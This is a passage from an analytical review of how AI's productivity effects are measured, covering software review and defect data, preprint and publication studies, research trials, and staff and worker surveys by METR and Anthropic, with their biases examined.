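Work pushed onto reviewers can also bias a comparison between colleagues. Suppose two engineers each complete 10 pull requests a month. One starts using AI and completes 16, while the other has more to review and completes 8. The AI user's output is now 1.6 times what it was and the colleague's is 0.8 times, so a difference-in-differences estimate based on these ratios gives a multiplier of 2. But the pair's total has risen only from 20 to 24, a multiplier of 1.2. The company-wide total avoids this error because it includes the reviewer's lost output. It does not account for harm from skipped reviews.

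Other evidence also indicates that review has slowed, but not by the same amount. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), a study of 22,000 developers by Faros, which also sells measurement tools, reports that median review time rose 441.5% and that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. Faros compared the two quarters in which each team used AI least with the two in which it used AI most, so its figures include the effects of everything else that changed in between. DX found that developers were less satisfied with how quickly they got reviews, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reviews took longer. Reock quotes Etsy's technology chief, who says that a delay that was tolerable when the code took two days to write feels unbearable when it takes ten minutes.

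### Reverts, churn and late defects

If hurried review lets bad code through, developers should later have to make more reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. At He and colleagues' company, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share that were reverts fell slightly. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, but the merge rate is weak evidence about quality because reviewers had become more lenient.

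The revert rate counts a defect only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change rather than fix it. Many teams would write a fix, and bug fixes were the fastest-growing category of work at this company. The researchers had no access to its issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in AI-written code. They also found that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning that they undid earlier work less often. This does not measure how often the AI's own work was later undone.

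He and colleagues also checked whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests, but new features also followed 4.8 points more often, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The test misses fixes by other developers and defects that take months to surface. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

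Churn, the rewriting or deletion of code, could reveal problems that developers fix without a revert. The available figures come mostly from firms that sell tools for tracking churn, and these firms benefit when managers worry about hidden problems. Harding (2024), whose firm, GitClear, sells such tools, defined churn as the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them, and projected that it would double between 2021 and 2024. Faros instead divides the lines deleted in a quarter by the lines added, and reports a rise of 861% with high AI use. If a team's code is not shrinking, its ratio can rise that much only if the team started out deleting no more than about one line for every ten it added. Faros acknowledges that the deletions could be rework of poor AI code, long-delayed cleaning of old systems, or engineers returning sooner to code they never liked.

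GitClear's later results are less alarming after adjusting for the volume of code. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* lists research from January 2026 in which heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. Their churn per line of durable code was therefore about 0.9 to 2.3 times that of non-users. GitClear adds that the gap in output partly reflects who uses AI most. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), Harding says of a newer study that churn had risen "only somewhat", although duplicated code was up 81% from its pre-AI level. Duplication does no immediate harm, but a developer who later corrects one copy may miss the others.

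Faros also reports that incidents, or failures in live systems, rose 242.7% per pull request. This is hard to reconcile with its reported rises of 57.9% in monthly incidents and 16.2% in merged pull requests per developer. With the same number of developers, those figures imply a rise of only about 36% in incidents per pull request. The 242.7% average may come from different teams or give a lot of weight to a few extreme ones. Even a 36% rise would be serious, and a count of merged pull requests would not include it.

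Some problems may not show up in the code for a long time. Engineering Enablement describes computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey's argument that teams accumulate "cognitive debt" when they accept AI-written code without understanding it as well as if they had written it. This causes trouble later, when someone has to change a system that nobody fully understands.

### Many measures instead of one

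Because any single count is weak, researchers have used many different ones, which makes their results hard to compare. Wittig and Mailach found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in 45 papers, and a typical paper used about five. Even to measure how long a task takes, some researchers timed people, while others asked them for a percentage, a rating or an account in an interview.

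They also sorted 167 reported results from the papers that studied productivity explicitly. Among results that relied on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% for objective measures. Some of this gap may come from how the questions were worded. A developer who disagrees that AI improves their productivity may mean that it has no effect or that it makes them less productive, and the answer does not show which. The tally also ignores the size of each effect and includes several results from some papers, so it is better evidence of a tendency to report positive results than of how much people overestimate their gains.

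The standard answer to the question of what to measure is the SPACE framework, which Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, proposed in 2021. The name stands for its five dimensions:

- satisfaction and well-being, including burnout
- performance, meaning whether the software works and helps its users
- activity, such as counts of commits and pull requests
- communication and collaboration, including the quality of reviews
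- efficiency and flow, such as delays and interruptions

Forsgren and colleagues advise teams to choose measures from at least three dimensions, to include at least one based on what developers report, and never to use activity counts alone. Counting pull requests as well as commits would not add a dimension, because both measure activity. They also recommend measures that are in tension with each other, so that people notice if a team improves one at the expense of the rest.

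At He and colleagues' company, a set of SPACE measures would have shown activity doubling while written feedback became rarer and careful review slower. It would not have shown whether the company benefited overall, because SPACE doesn't include the weights needed to calculate the value multiplier, such as how many extra pull requests make up for a lost review. SPACE also doesn't estimate what the same people would have done without AI, so a researcher still needs a trial or a comparison group for every measure.

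Developers can rate the same tool differently on different dimensions of productivity. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied with it, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, and the correlation between the two answers was only 0.34. In interviews, developers also mentioned keeping up their technical expertise and feeling ownership of their work, which may take years to affect output.

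Performance is the dimension closest to value and the hardest to measure for one person. Forsgren and colleagues point out that most software is the work of many people, that managers may give a good developer an unimportant task, and that excellent code may not help the business. Reock reports that Uber now counts features shipped per engineer, on the grounds that features measure value and pull requests measure activity. Features are closer to what users want, but they also differ greatly in value, and a team can split one into several.

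He and colleagues add that frameworks such as SPACE assume that people write the code. One of Forsgren and colleagues' examples of activity in SPACE is the number of reviews a developer completes. That number would have risen at the company He and colleagues studied, mainly because people were approving twice as many pull requests without comment.

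## Evidence on scientists' output

To check whether scientists publish more once they use AI, researchers need to know what each scientist publishes and who uses AI. Databases list most papers with their authors and dates, but it is hard to know who uses AI. Coding agents leave traces in a project's files, whereas a scientist who drafts an introduction with ChatGPT leaves only the wording. Most researchers therefore infer AI use from the text of the papers.

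### Preprints after ChatGPT

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). To estimate whether AI had helped write later abstracts, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first abstract whose estimate crossed a threshold, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors whose abstracts never crossed it.

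Scientists who adopted AI posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gain ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This pattern is consistent with AI mainly helping people write in a second language.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption this way produces an apparent rise in output even when AI has no effect. Suppose a detector flags 15% of papers at random, and an author posts one paper a month on average. The months before the first flagged paper contain only unflagged papers, so average output in those months is 0.85. Later months can contain both kinds, so the average returns to 1. Output appears to rise by about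 18% (1/0.85), although the author's underlying rate has not changed.

They then repeated the *Science* analysis on arXiv data with flags that had nothing to do with AI. Their replication of the original analysis gave a 43% rise in output. Flagging papers at random gave 35%, and flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 45%. The original detector gave a 12% rise for 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

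Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the artefact is real but argued that it explains only part of the gain. They tried other comparisons that avoid or subtract the artefact, and each still gave a positive result.

| Comparison | Rise in preprints |
|---|---|
| Original method, arXiv | 36% |
| Adopters' output in early 2024 against early 2022 | 17% to 25% |
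| Excess over random flags that mark as many papers | 13% to 20% |
| Comparison group that includes later adopters | 7% |

The ranges depend on how strict a threshold the detector uses. The 17% to 25% estimate has no comparison group, so it includes anything else that raised these authors' output over the two years. The 7% estimate probably understates the association, because people in the comparison group who adopted AI later may have gained from it too. None of the four figures shows whether AI caused the rise, since authors, like developers, may start using AI when a busy period begins.

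Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted arXiv submissions instead of using detectors. Submissions outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, close to the archive's historical rate. This favours the smaller estimates. If a third of authors had taken up AI and each had posted 36% more papers, submissions would have ended up 12% higher, which would be hard to miss. If each had posted 7% more, submissions would have ended up only about 2% higher.

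Later, from December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science ran 17% above their trend. The rise followed a series of releases of models that can work alone for long periods. It was largest in mathematics, at 27%, and was 9% in astrophysics, while quantitative biology fell 12% below its trend. Contaldi suggests that fields gain more if their work consists of formal reasoning and writing rather than experiments. Annual growth rose from 4.3% to 21.6% in theoretical particle physics but fell from 13.8% to 10.6% in experimental particle physics.

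The timing does not prove that AI caused the jump. In the one available survey, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent, though they may rely on other AI tools. The size of the jump also depends on the comparison. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) puts mathematics preprints 33.5% above the previous year through August, but only 11.9% above what growth in other fields would predict. If AI also raised output in those other fields, the 11.9% figure leaves out part of its effect.

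### Journal articles and citations

Preprints have not passed peer review, so the extra ones may never become publications. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied peer-reviewed articles by 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They classified researchers as AI-assisted if words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release also became more frequent in their titles and abstracts. Compared with researchers who had similar records beforehand, the AI-assisted group published 19% more articles in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Other ways of classifying researchers gave estimates of 52% to 88% for 2025.

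These figures are much larger than the corrected ones for preprints, and they may overstate AI's effect. A change in an author's wording can be detected only if the author keeps publishing, so the classification still depends partly on output. If the comparison group includes people who stopped publishing, the estimated gain is too large. A 19% rise in 2023 also looks early for an effect of ChatGPT, which appeared only in late November 2022, because journals often take many months to review an article. Some of these authors might have published more anyway. Anthropic's randomised trial with social scientists found an increase in new projects but not in papers after six months, though that is a short time to finish a paper.

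Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

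The researchers identified AI use by training a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, papers that used AI as a research method. Most of these papers analysed data with machine learning, long before ChatGPT. The classifier agreed well with human experts, but it would miss a biologist who used a chatbot to write code or prose and did not mention it. The threefold gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of today's assistants.

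Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish more than those who don't, but this gap doesn't measure how much machine learning raises a scientist's productivity. They counted a scientist as an AI user after a single AI paper, and only 0.75% of papers qualified. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance, a scientist with 30 papers would have about a 20% chance of counting as a user, and one with 10 papers about a 7% chance. AI users would therefore be more prolific even if AI did nothing for them. The gap remained among scientists with similar early careers, but those who went on to publish more still had more chances to be counted. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

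### What a paper is worth when writing is cheap

The problem with counting output is worse for papers, because a paper's value lies in its findings and AI makes the text quick to produce. A polished manuscript used to take weeks to write, so its existence was some evidence that the authors thought the work was worth the effort, but an author can now write up a weak result in a day.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of preprints' writing, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

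The researchers conclude that complex AI-written prose often hides weak work. The detector may contribute to this pattern because it tends to miss authors who rewrite the AI's text. The papers it flags may therefore come disproportionately from less careful authors, who might have done weaker work without AI too. Either way, editors can no longer treat fluent writing as a sign of quality.

The extra journal articles do not seem to be mostly weak. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average prestige of the journals in which AI-assisted authors published rose by about 1%, and that they published more both inside and outside the top 5% of journals. Each author's best journal placement in a year improved by 5% and the worst fell by 3%, but only the improvement remained after adjusting for the number of articles. Journal prestige is a rough measure of quality, but by this measure there is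 no sign that publishing more lowered quality in these fields.

AI can also improve papers while making them take longer to finish, and a count of papers reflects only the added time. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots in which two computer science conferences offered authors an AI review of their drafts. Among theory-paper authors, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

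Counting each person's papers can also miss gains when researchers write fewer papers together. Suppose two mathematicians write two joint papers a year, and with AI each writes two alone instead. Each still has two papers, a multiplier of 1, but together they produce four instead of two. This may be happening, since Contaldi found that the number of single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics.

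Mathematics submissions to arXiv outside computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two thirds of the rise came from an increase in the number of distinct authors, which Contaldi takes as evidence that a few prolific people were not the main cause. Newcomers did not necessarily write most of the extra papers, though, because a mathematician who goes from one paper a year to two is about twice as likely to appear in any given month, and so is counted as an extra author rather than a more productive one. The count became even harder to interpret from October 2026, when arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month.

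Adding up the gains of individual scientists overstates the gain to science as a whole if their extra papers overlap. Hao and colleagues mapped papers by how similar their subjects were, and found that papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of subjects than the same number of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that more people were working on similar problems without building on each other's work.

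### Trials with working researchers

One paper seemed to have avoided these problems by measuring discoveries instead of publications. In November 2024 Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at MIT, posted a study of a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to the news site The Decoder, Toner-Rodgers claimed that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations. The study was widely discussed by the press and economists. In May 2025 MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The figures are therefore not usable as evidence, though they still circulate in older articles.

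The true experiments are smaller or measure less. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) timed five researchers as they tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and social science, one result per paper. They made 50 attempts on randomly assigned papers, half with a coding agent and half without any generative AI. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. Five sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none with AI did, so the real gap was probably larger.

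The five participants were among the paper's authors, and the researchers did not check whether the reproductions were correct. Rerunning existing code is also unusually well suited to an agent. But the agent completed 19 of its 25 sessions without help after a person started it. A researcher who did other work in the meantime would have spent very little time on the task, so the multiplier on their own labour could be far above 2.11.

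*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists used a tool built by Google DeepMind to write an 8,000-word report summarising research on the stability of a system of Atlantic Ocean currents. The tool recorded about 46.5 hours of work. The scientists estimated that a comparable report would usually take 100 to 200 hours, which implies a multiplier of 2.2 to 4.3.

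The study had no comparison group, and its estimate came from people who were also authors. The estimate is also not very consistent, since 38% of participants in a later survey put the speedup at seven times or more, which would mean at least 325 hours by hand. The recorded time leaves out work done outside the tool. The scientists still contributed 58.3% of the final content.

The largest experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested only AI feedback. It took 31,020 arXiv preprints from the first half of 2024, chose half at random, and emailed their authors a link to AI comments on their paper. In the following month, these authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the rest. Few authors revise in any given month, so this amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. As in Anthropic's trial, the estimate is an average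 that includes people who ignored the offer. The experiment counted revisions rather than new papers, and it did not measure whether the papers got better.

Larger trials of researchers' productivity are planned. Huang, Long and Pi registered one with more than 400 students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity* (2025). *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026) registers another, mainly for PhD students and junior economists, that runs until June 2028.

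### When AI produces the result

In all of these trials, a person set the task and remained responsible for the answer. In mathematics, AI now often does the central work itself. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a language model to analyze authors' statements about AI use in 32,944 mathematics preprints. The share that disclosed a substantive contribution, such as constructing or formally checking a proof, rose from 1.39% in March 2026 to 14.09% in the first 20 days of August. AI helped to construct proofs in 1,225 papers. Authors who disclosed substantive contributions described 510 named open problems as fully resolved. The true share of AI-assisted papers is probably higher, since some authors will not have disclosed their use.

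*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a more extreme case. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeros of a certain function lie. The model proved that more than 66% of those zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from a previous best of about 42%. Without AI the employee would have proved nothing, so calculating a productivity multiplier would mean dividing by zero. Comparing the result with a mathematician's work would give a number, but it would describe the model rather than the employee.

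It can also be unclear whose output a result is. In September OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours, and they proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Mathematicians outside the company had been working towards the same result with AI, and they disagree with OpenAI about what prompted its attempt. Many ordinary papers now combine human and AI work. Contaldi, for example, directed an AI agent that collected the arXiv data, analysed it and wrote the first draft.

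Gusev and Bernal Neira tried this on a larger scale. They gave groups of commercial AI agents a short description of a topic or field, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

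When agents draft results faster than a researcher can check them, checking time limits the researcher's output. Suppose a theorist needs 100 hours to reach a result by hand and 20 hours to check one that an agent has produced. The theorist's multiplier on checked results is then 5, however many drafts the agents write. If only half the drafts are worth keeping, the multiplier falls to 2.5. Proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a formal proof, can greatly shorten the checking. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and decide whether the theorem matters.

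If nobody checks the results, output depends mainly on how much computing power someone buys. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the fluid-flow proof would have cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars. For work like this, results per dollar or per hour of an expert's attention are easier to define than results per person.

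## What engineers and researchers report about themselves

Counts of pull requests and papers don't measure the value of each one. The people who did the work have some idea of that value and of how much they would have done without AI, so many researchers ask them. Surveys are cheap and can cover work that leaves no public record, but people can give confident answers that are wrong. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

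### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X and its staff's professional contacts, and it also surveyed its own employees. About 70% received payment, $200 on average. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years, programming with AI for 19 months and using coding agents for 7 months. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

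Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though its staff and their contacts were much more willing. A low response rate can distort the results badly. Suppose one developer in five has doubled their output with AI, the rest have gained little, and the first group is four times as likely to answer an email about AI. Half of the replies will then come from the first group. METR says its results plausibly suffer from this bias, because people who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it more than most, or have unusual views on it.

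METR asked one question about speed and three about value:

- Speed: how much less time the respondent's tasks take with the AI tools available around March 2026.
- Months: how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's.
- Copies: if the team had to replace the respondent with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
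- Fraction: what fraction of the value of their work the respondent would have produced without AI.

Someone whose work is twice as valuable with AI should answer two months, two copies and one half.

In METR's survey, the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR asked one of the value questions for three dates, and the median respondent recalled 1.3x for March 2025, gave 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

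METR correctly predicted that people would report higher numbers for speed than for value, but it was surprised that the gap was so small. It had expected many people to report Cadillac tasks, such as building a small website that might take 30 times as long by hand. The survey's medians can be explained without such tasks. The engineer in the earlier example, who codes for half the day and codes five times as fast with AI, has a new-task speedup of 3 and a value multiplier of 2.2. The gap could also be small because people answered about speed when asked about value, which METR thinks is common.

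### What METR's checks can show

METR gave each respondent points for answers that made little sense, and removed the 10 people out of 359 who scored more than five. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to at least 150%, followed by a value multiplier that fell over time. Only about a third of respondents received no points. Most of METR's main results do not depend on how strict this filter is, but the median for speed does, because it lies close to the boundary between two answers.

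The three value questions agreed only moderately with each other. The reciprocal of the answer to the fraction question should have been about the same as the multiplier from the months question, but the two differed noticeably. Some of that difference could be real, because a second month on a project may add less value than the first. Suppose the first month is worth 2 units and the second is worth 1, and with AI a researcher delivers all 3 units in one month. Without AI this would have taken two months, which gives a multiplier of 2. But one month without AI would have produced two thirds of the value, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. METR also expected the answers about copies to be higher than those about months, since several people have to coordinate, but did not clearly find this.

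Agreement between answers to the questions would suggest that respondents have a stable belief rather than a random guess, but it cannot show that the belief is true. METR also points out that respondents may have noticed the overlap and matched their answers. The 1.3 that people recalled for March 2025 is limited in the same way. METR notes that it fits what the developers in its first trial believed at that time, but those developers were wrong.

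METR then closely read the answers of the seven people who claimed a multiplier of at least 10 on two or more value questions. Two had public results, and METR was confident that both were overstating their gains. Two others described feats that did not match METR's sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. This is good evidence that the highest answers are unreliable, but seven people out of 349 barely affect a median, and METR did not check the work of typical respondents in the same way.

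METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They know METR's findings that people overestimate gains from AI, so they may have corrected for this, or overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or be less free to switch to the tasks where it helps most. METR weakly favours the view that its staff's estimates are more accurate. If so, other respondents would give lower estimates after reading the same research, but the survey cannot distinguish between the four explanations.

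METR also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools, reasoning that someone who has really doubled their output should be willing to give up a lot. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. A freelancer who keeps everything they earn would lose the same share of their income without AI if their multiplier were 1.4 (0.4/1.4 = 29%), and half if it were 2. The match with the lower end of METR's range may be a coincidence, because an employee's gains go mostly to the employer. The answers also varied enormously, and some people offered more than their whole salary. METR had Claude estimate the salaries from each person's employer and location. METR calls this evidence weak.

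### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. It recruited 68 through posts on internal Slack channels and 64 from a group of 207 people on 20 teams whom it messaged directly. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive, a multiplier of 1.5. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

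Anthropic began its *Claude at Work Survey* by asking for the respondent's name. It acknowledges that staff who answer under their own names about their employer's product may make it sound better than it is. The productivity question offered eight answers: one for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done in the same time, from "0-20%" up to "more than 100%". Someone who got twelve times as much done would choose the same answer as someone who got slightly more than twice as much done. About 14% of respondents chose that top answer, so the average depends on what number Anthropic assigned to it. Counting those people at 200% instead of 100% would raise the average by about 14 percentage points.

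The 50% is closer to a measure of quantity than of value. The question was about how much people got done, and the survey's companion question on output volume gave lines of code as an example, with a warning that they are not always a good proxy. A rough correction is possible because staff said that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Since 59% of all work involved Claude, this new work was 16% of the total. If total output is 1.5 times what it would have been, the new work accounts for 0.24 of that 1.5 and the rest for 1.26. The multiplier would then lie between 1.26, if the new work were worthless, and 1.5, if it were worth as much as the rest. This takes the 50% at face value and treats shares of work as shares of output.

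For almost every kind of task in the survey, staff also reported spending somewhat less time and seeing a larger rise in the volume of work. But the answers about time were split, and some people spent significantly more time on tasks with Claude. They mentioned cleaning up its code and working to understand code they had not written. One said that Claude helped them persist with tasks they would once have abandoned immediately, which takes more time but may be worth it.

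Anthropic published smaller surveys with its next models. In one, 16 people reported gains from Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. A single answer of 700% accounts for 44 percentage points of that mean. METR (2026) criticised an internal staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and recommended a larger sample, a different framing and finer answer options.

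### The fourfold figure

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. According to Anthropic, the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This condition was probably meant to exclude work done only because AI makes it easy. If respondents followed it strictly, their answers would be closer to an old-task speedup, which is usually a lower limit on the value multiplier. But a researcher can stay on the same project and still add many quick analyses that would not have been worth doing by hand.

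Anthropic says the true gain was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's definitions or their own biases, but it still considers the claim plausible. The model's system card, Anthropic's April report on its capabilities and risks, describes another survey, of 18 staff. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a conversation to clarify the question, as they had with the previous model.

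Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety nonprofit, argues that nobody outside the company can interpret the fourfold figure. It could mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. It could mean that AI is worth as much as hiring three more people like each employee, a weaker claim because people working in parallel get in each other's way. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or only that AI did three quarters of the work. The post's low-confidence guess is that the true figure under the first meaning is about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone.

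That guess is not based on measurement, but the post also gives a way to test the larger number. The author calculates that if Anthropic's researchers worked four times as fast at everything, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a danger sign. Anthropic estimates in its system card that overall progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2, and that reaching 2 would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported. The author thinks a fivefold gain would be enough. These estimates are so far apart that Anthropic must either have a very different model of how research turns into progress or not take its staff's fourfold figure literally.

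Anthropic has not published a newer staff figure in the system cards for its later models. In June, in the card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that its internal measures include direct productivity estimates, but it withholds most of them for competitive reasons. It concluded that month that AI assistance was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. In July, in the card for Claude Opus 5, it wrote only that AI assistance was "short" of doing so. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic included the findings in the September card. METR expected the new model to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had, but suspected that the original fourfold reports were too high. It had not examined how Anthropic collected those reports.

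### Workers further from the AI companies

Staff at an AI company and volunteers for a survey about AI are probably among the heaviest users. Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025) covered a broader group of technically skilled workers in industries where AI use was likely, with 1,963 responses collected between January and March 2025. Half of the users spent two hours a week or less with AI models, and respondents expected only a modest loss of productivity if they had to stop. Even if a person did ten hours' work in those two hours, the multiplier over a 40-hour week would be only 1.2. METR's respondents recalled a value multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025.

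The largest survey, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), had 81,000 respondents, all Claude users. People in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations described the largest gains, most often because they could do new kinds of work. Among respondents who described a specific effect on their productivity, 48% named this wider scope and 40% named speed, according to The Decoder's *Claude survey*. If someone could not have done the work at all without AI, there is no sensible answer to how long it would have taken them. Respondents who give a number anyway may be counting the months needed to learn the skill, or the time a specialist would need.

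### Why self-reports may run high

METR believes speed is easier to estimate than value, because people can picture doing a task without AI but cannot easily picture a month without AI, in which they would have chosen different tasks. It suspects that Anthropic's respondents compared the time their current work takes with the time it would take without AI. That comparison gives the new-task speedup, which is usually the highest of the three multipliers.

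AI may also make work feel easier without making it faster. An engineer Anthropic interviewed said that Claude had greatly reduced the energy needed to want to start on a problem. That is a real benefit and may lead people to do more, but they may also remember easier work as having taken less time than it did.

Respondents also report on their own work and rarely see the burden it puts on other people. *Vibe Coding* describes a 2025 report by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, that compared survey answers with activity records. Most respondents felt that AI had boosted their work, but the records showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing pull requests.

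Two trials that compared developers' own estimates with measured results imply opposite corrections to self-reports. In METR's first trial, developers believed they had a multiplier of 1.25, but the measured one was 0.84, about two thirds as large. Applying that ratio to the 1.4 to 2 in METR's survey gives 0.9 to 1.3. In the first Copilot trial, freelancers guessed a gain of 35% but had a multiplier of 2.26. If they meant speed, applying their ratio to the survey range gives 2.3 to 3.3. Both trials used tools that are now far out of date.

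Surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments. METR cautions that timing may explain part of this difference, because most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. As far as METR knows, only its first trial collected both survey and experimental evidence from the same people about the same quantity.

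### Asking better questions

METR recommends surveys despite these problems because every alternative also has gaps. Trials become more expensive as working without AI becomes more unpleasant, activity records do not show which work was valuable, and benchmarks cover only tasks that are easy to grade. A company can survey its staff within days about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The Redwood Research post also describes a careful survey as one of the best available ways to assess gains inside AI companies, which is why its author was so unhappy with the fourfold figure.

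METR's main advice is to define the question carefully and ask about value. It also suggests asking managers, or people who study productivity for the company, instead of the engineers themselves. These people help decide how much to spend on AI tools, so they have a reason to be accurate, and they are judging somebody else's work. But managers see what a team delivers without seeing how long each piece would have taken without AI, and a manager whose superiors have ordered a doubling of output is not neutral.

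METR also wants samples large enough that a few answers cannot change the result, and shorter questionnaires, since many of its respondents complained of fatigue. Redwood Research's post puts less weight on a representative sample than on finding employees who understand exactly what each definition means and are interested in forecasting AI. This would reduce confusion about the question, but METR's experience with its own staff suggests that when well-informed people give lower answers, it is hard to tell whether they are more accurate or merely more cautious. The post also asks companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and would prefer that an outside group run the survey the same way at every company.

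METR also proposes changes to its question about salaries. It would actually take AI tools away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month, so that people have a reason to answer honestly. It would also ask employers, who receive most of the benefit. Finally, it would ask how much people would give up to keep other things that help them work, such as the internet or a calendar, because someone who would also give up 29% of their salary for a calendar has probably not given a meaningful estimate of AI's value.

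METR wants to survey the same people again. If their errors stay about the same size, a rise in their answers would be more reliable than any single answer, and would not depend on their memory of the previous year. METR could also compare the 2.5 that respondents forecast for March 2027 with what they report then.

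## Estimates by AI judges

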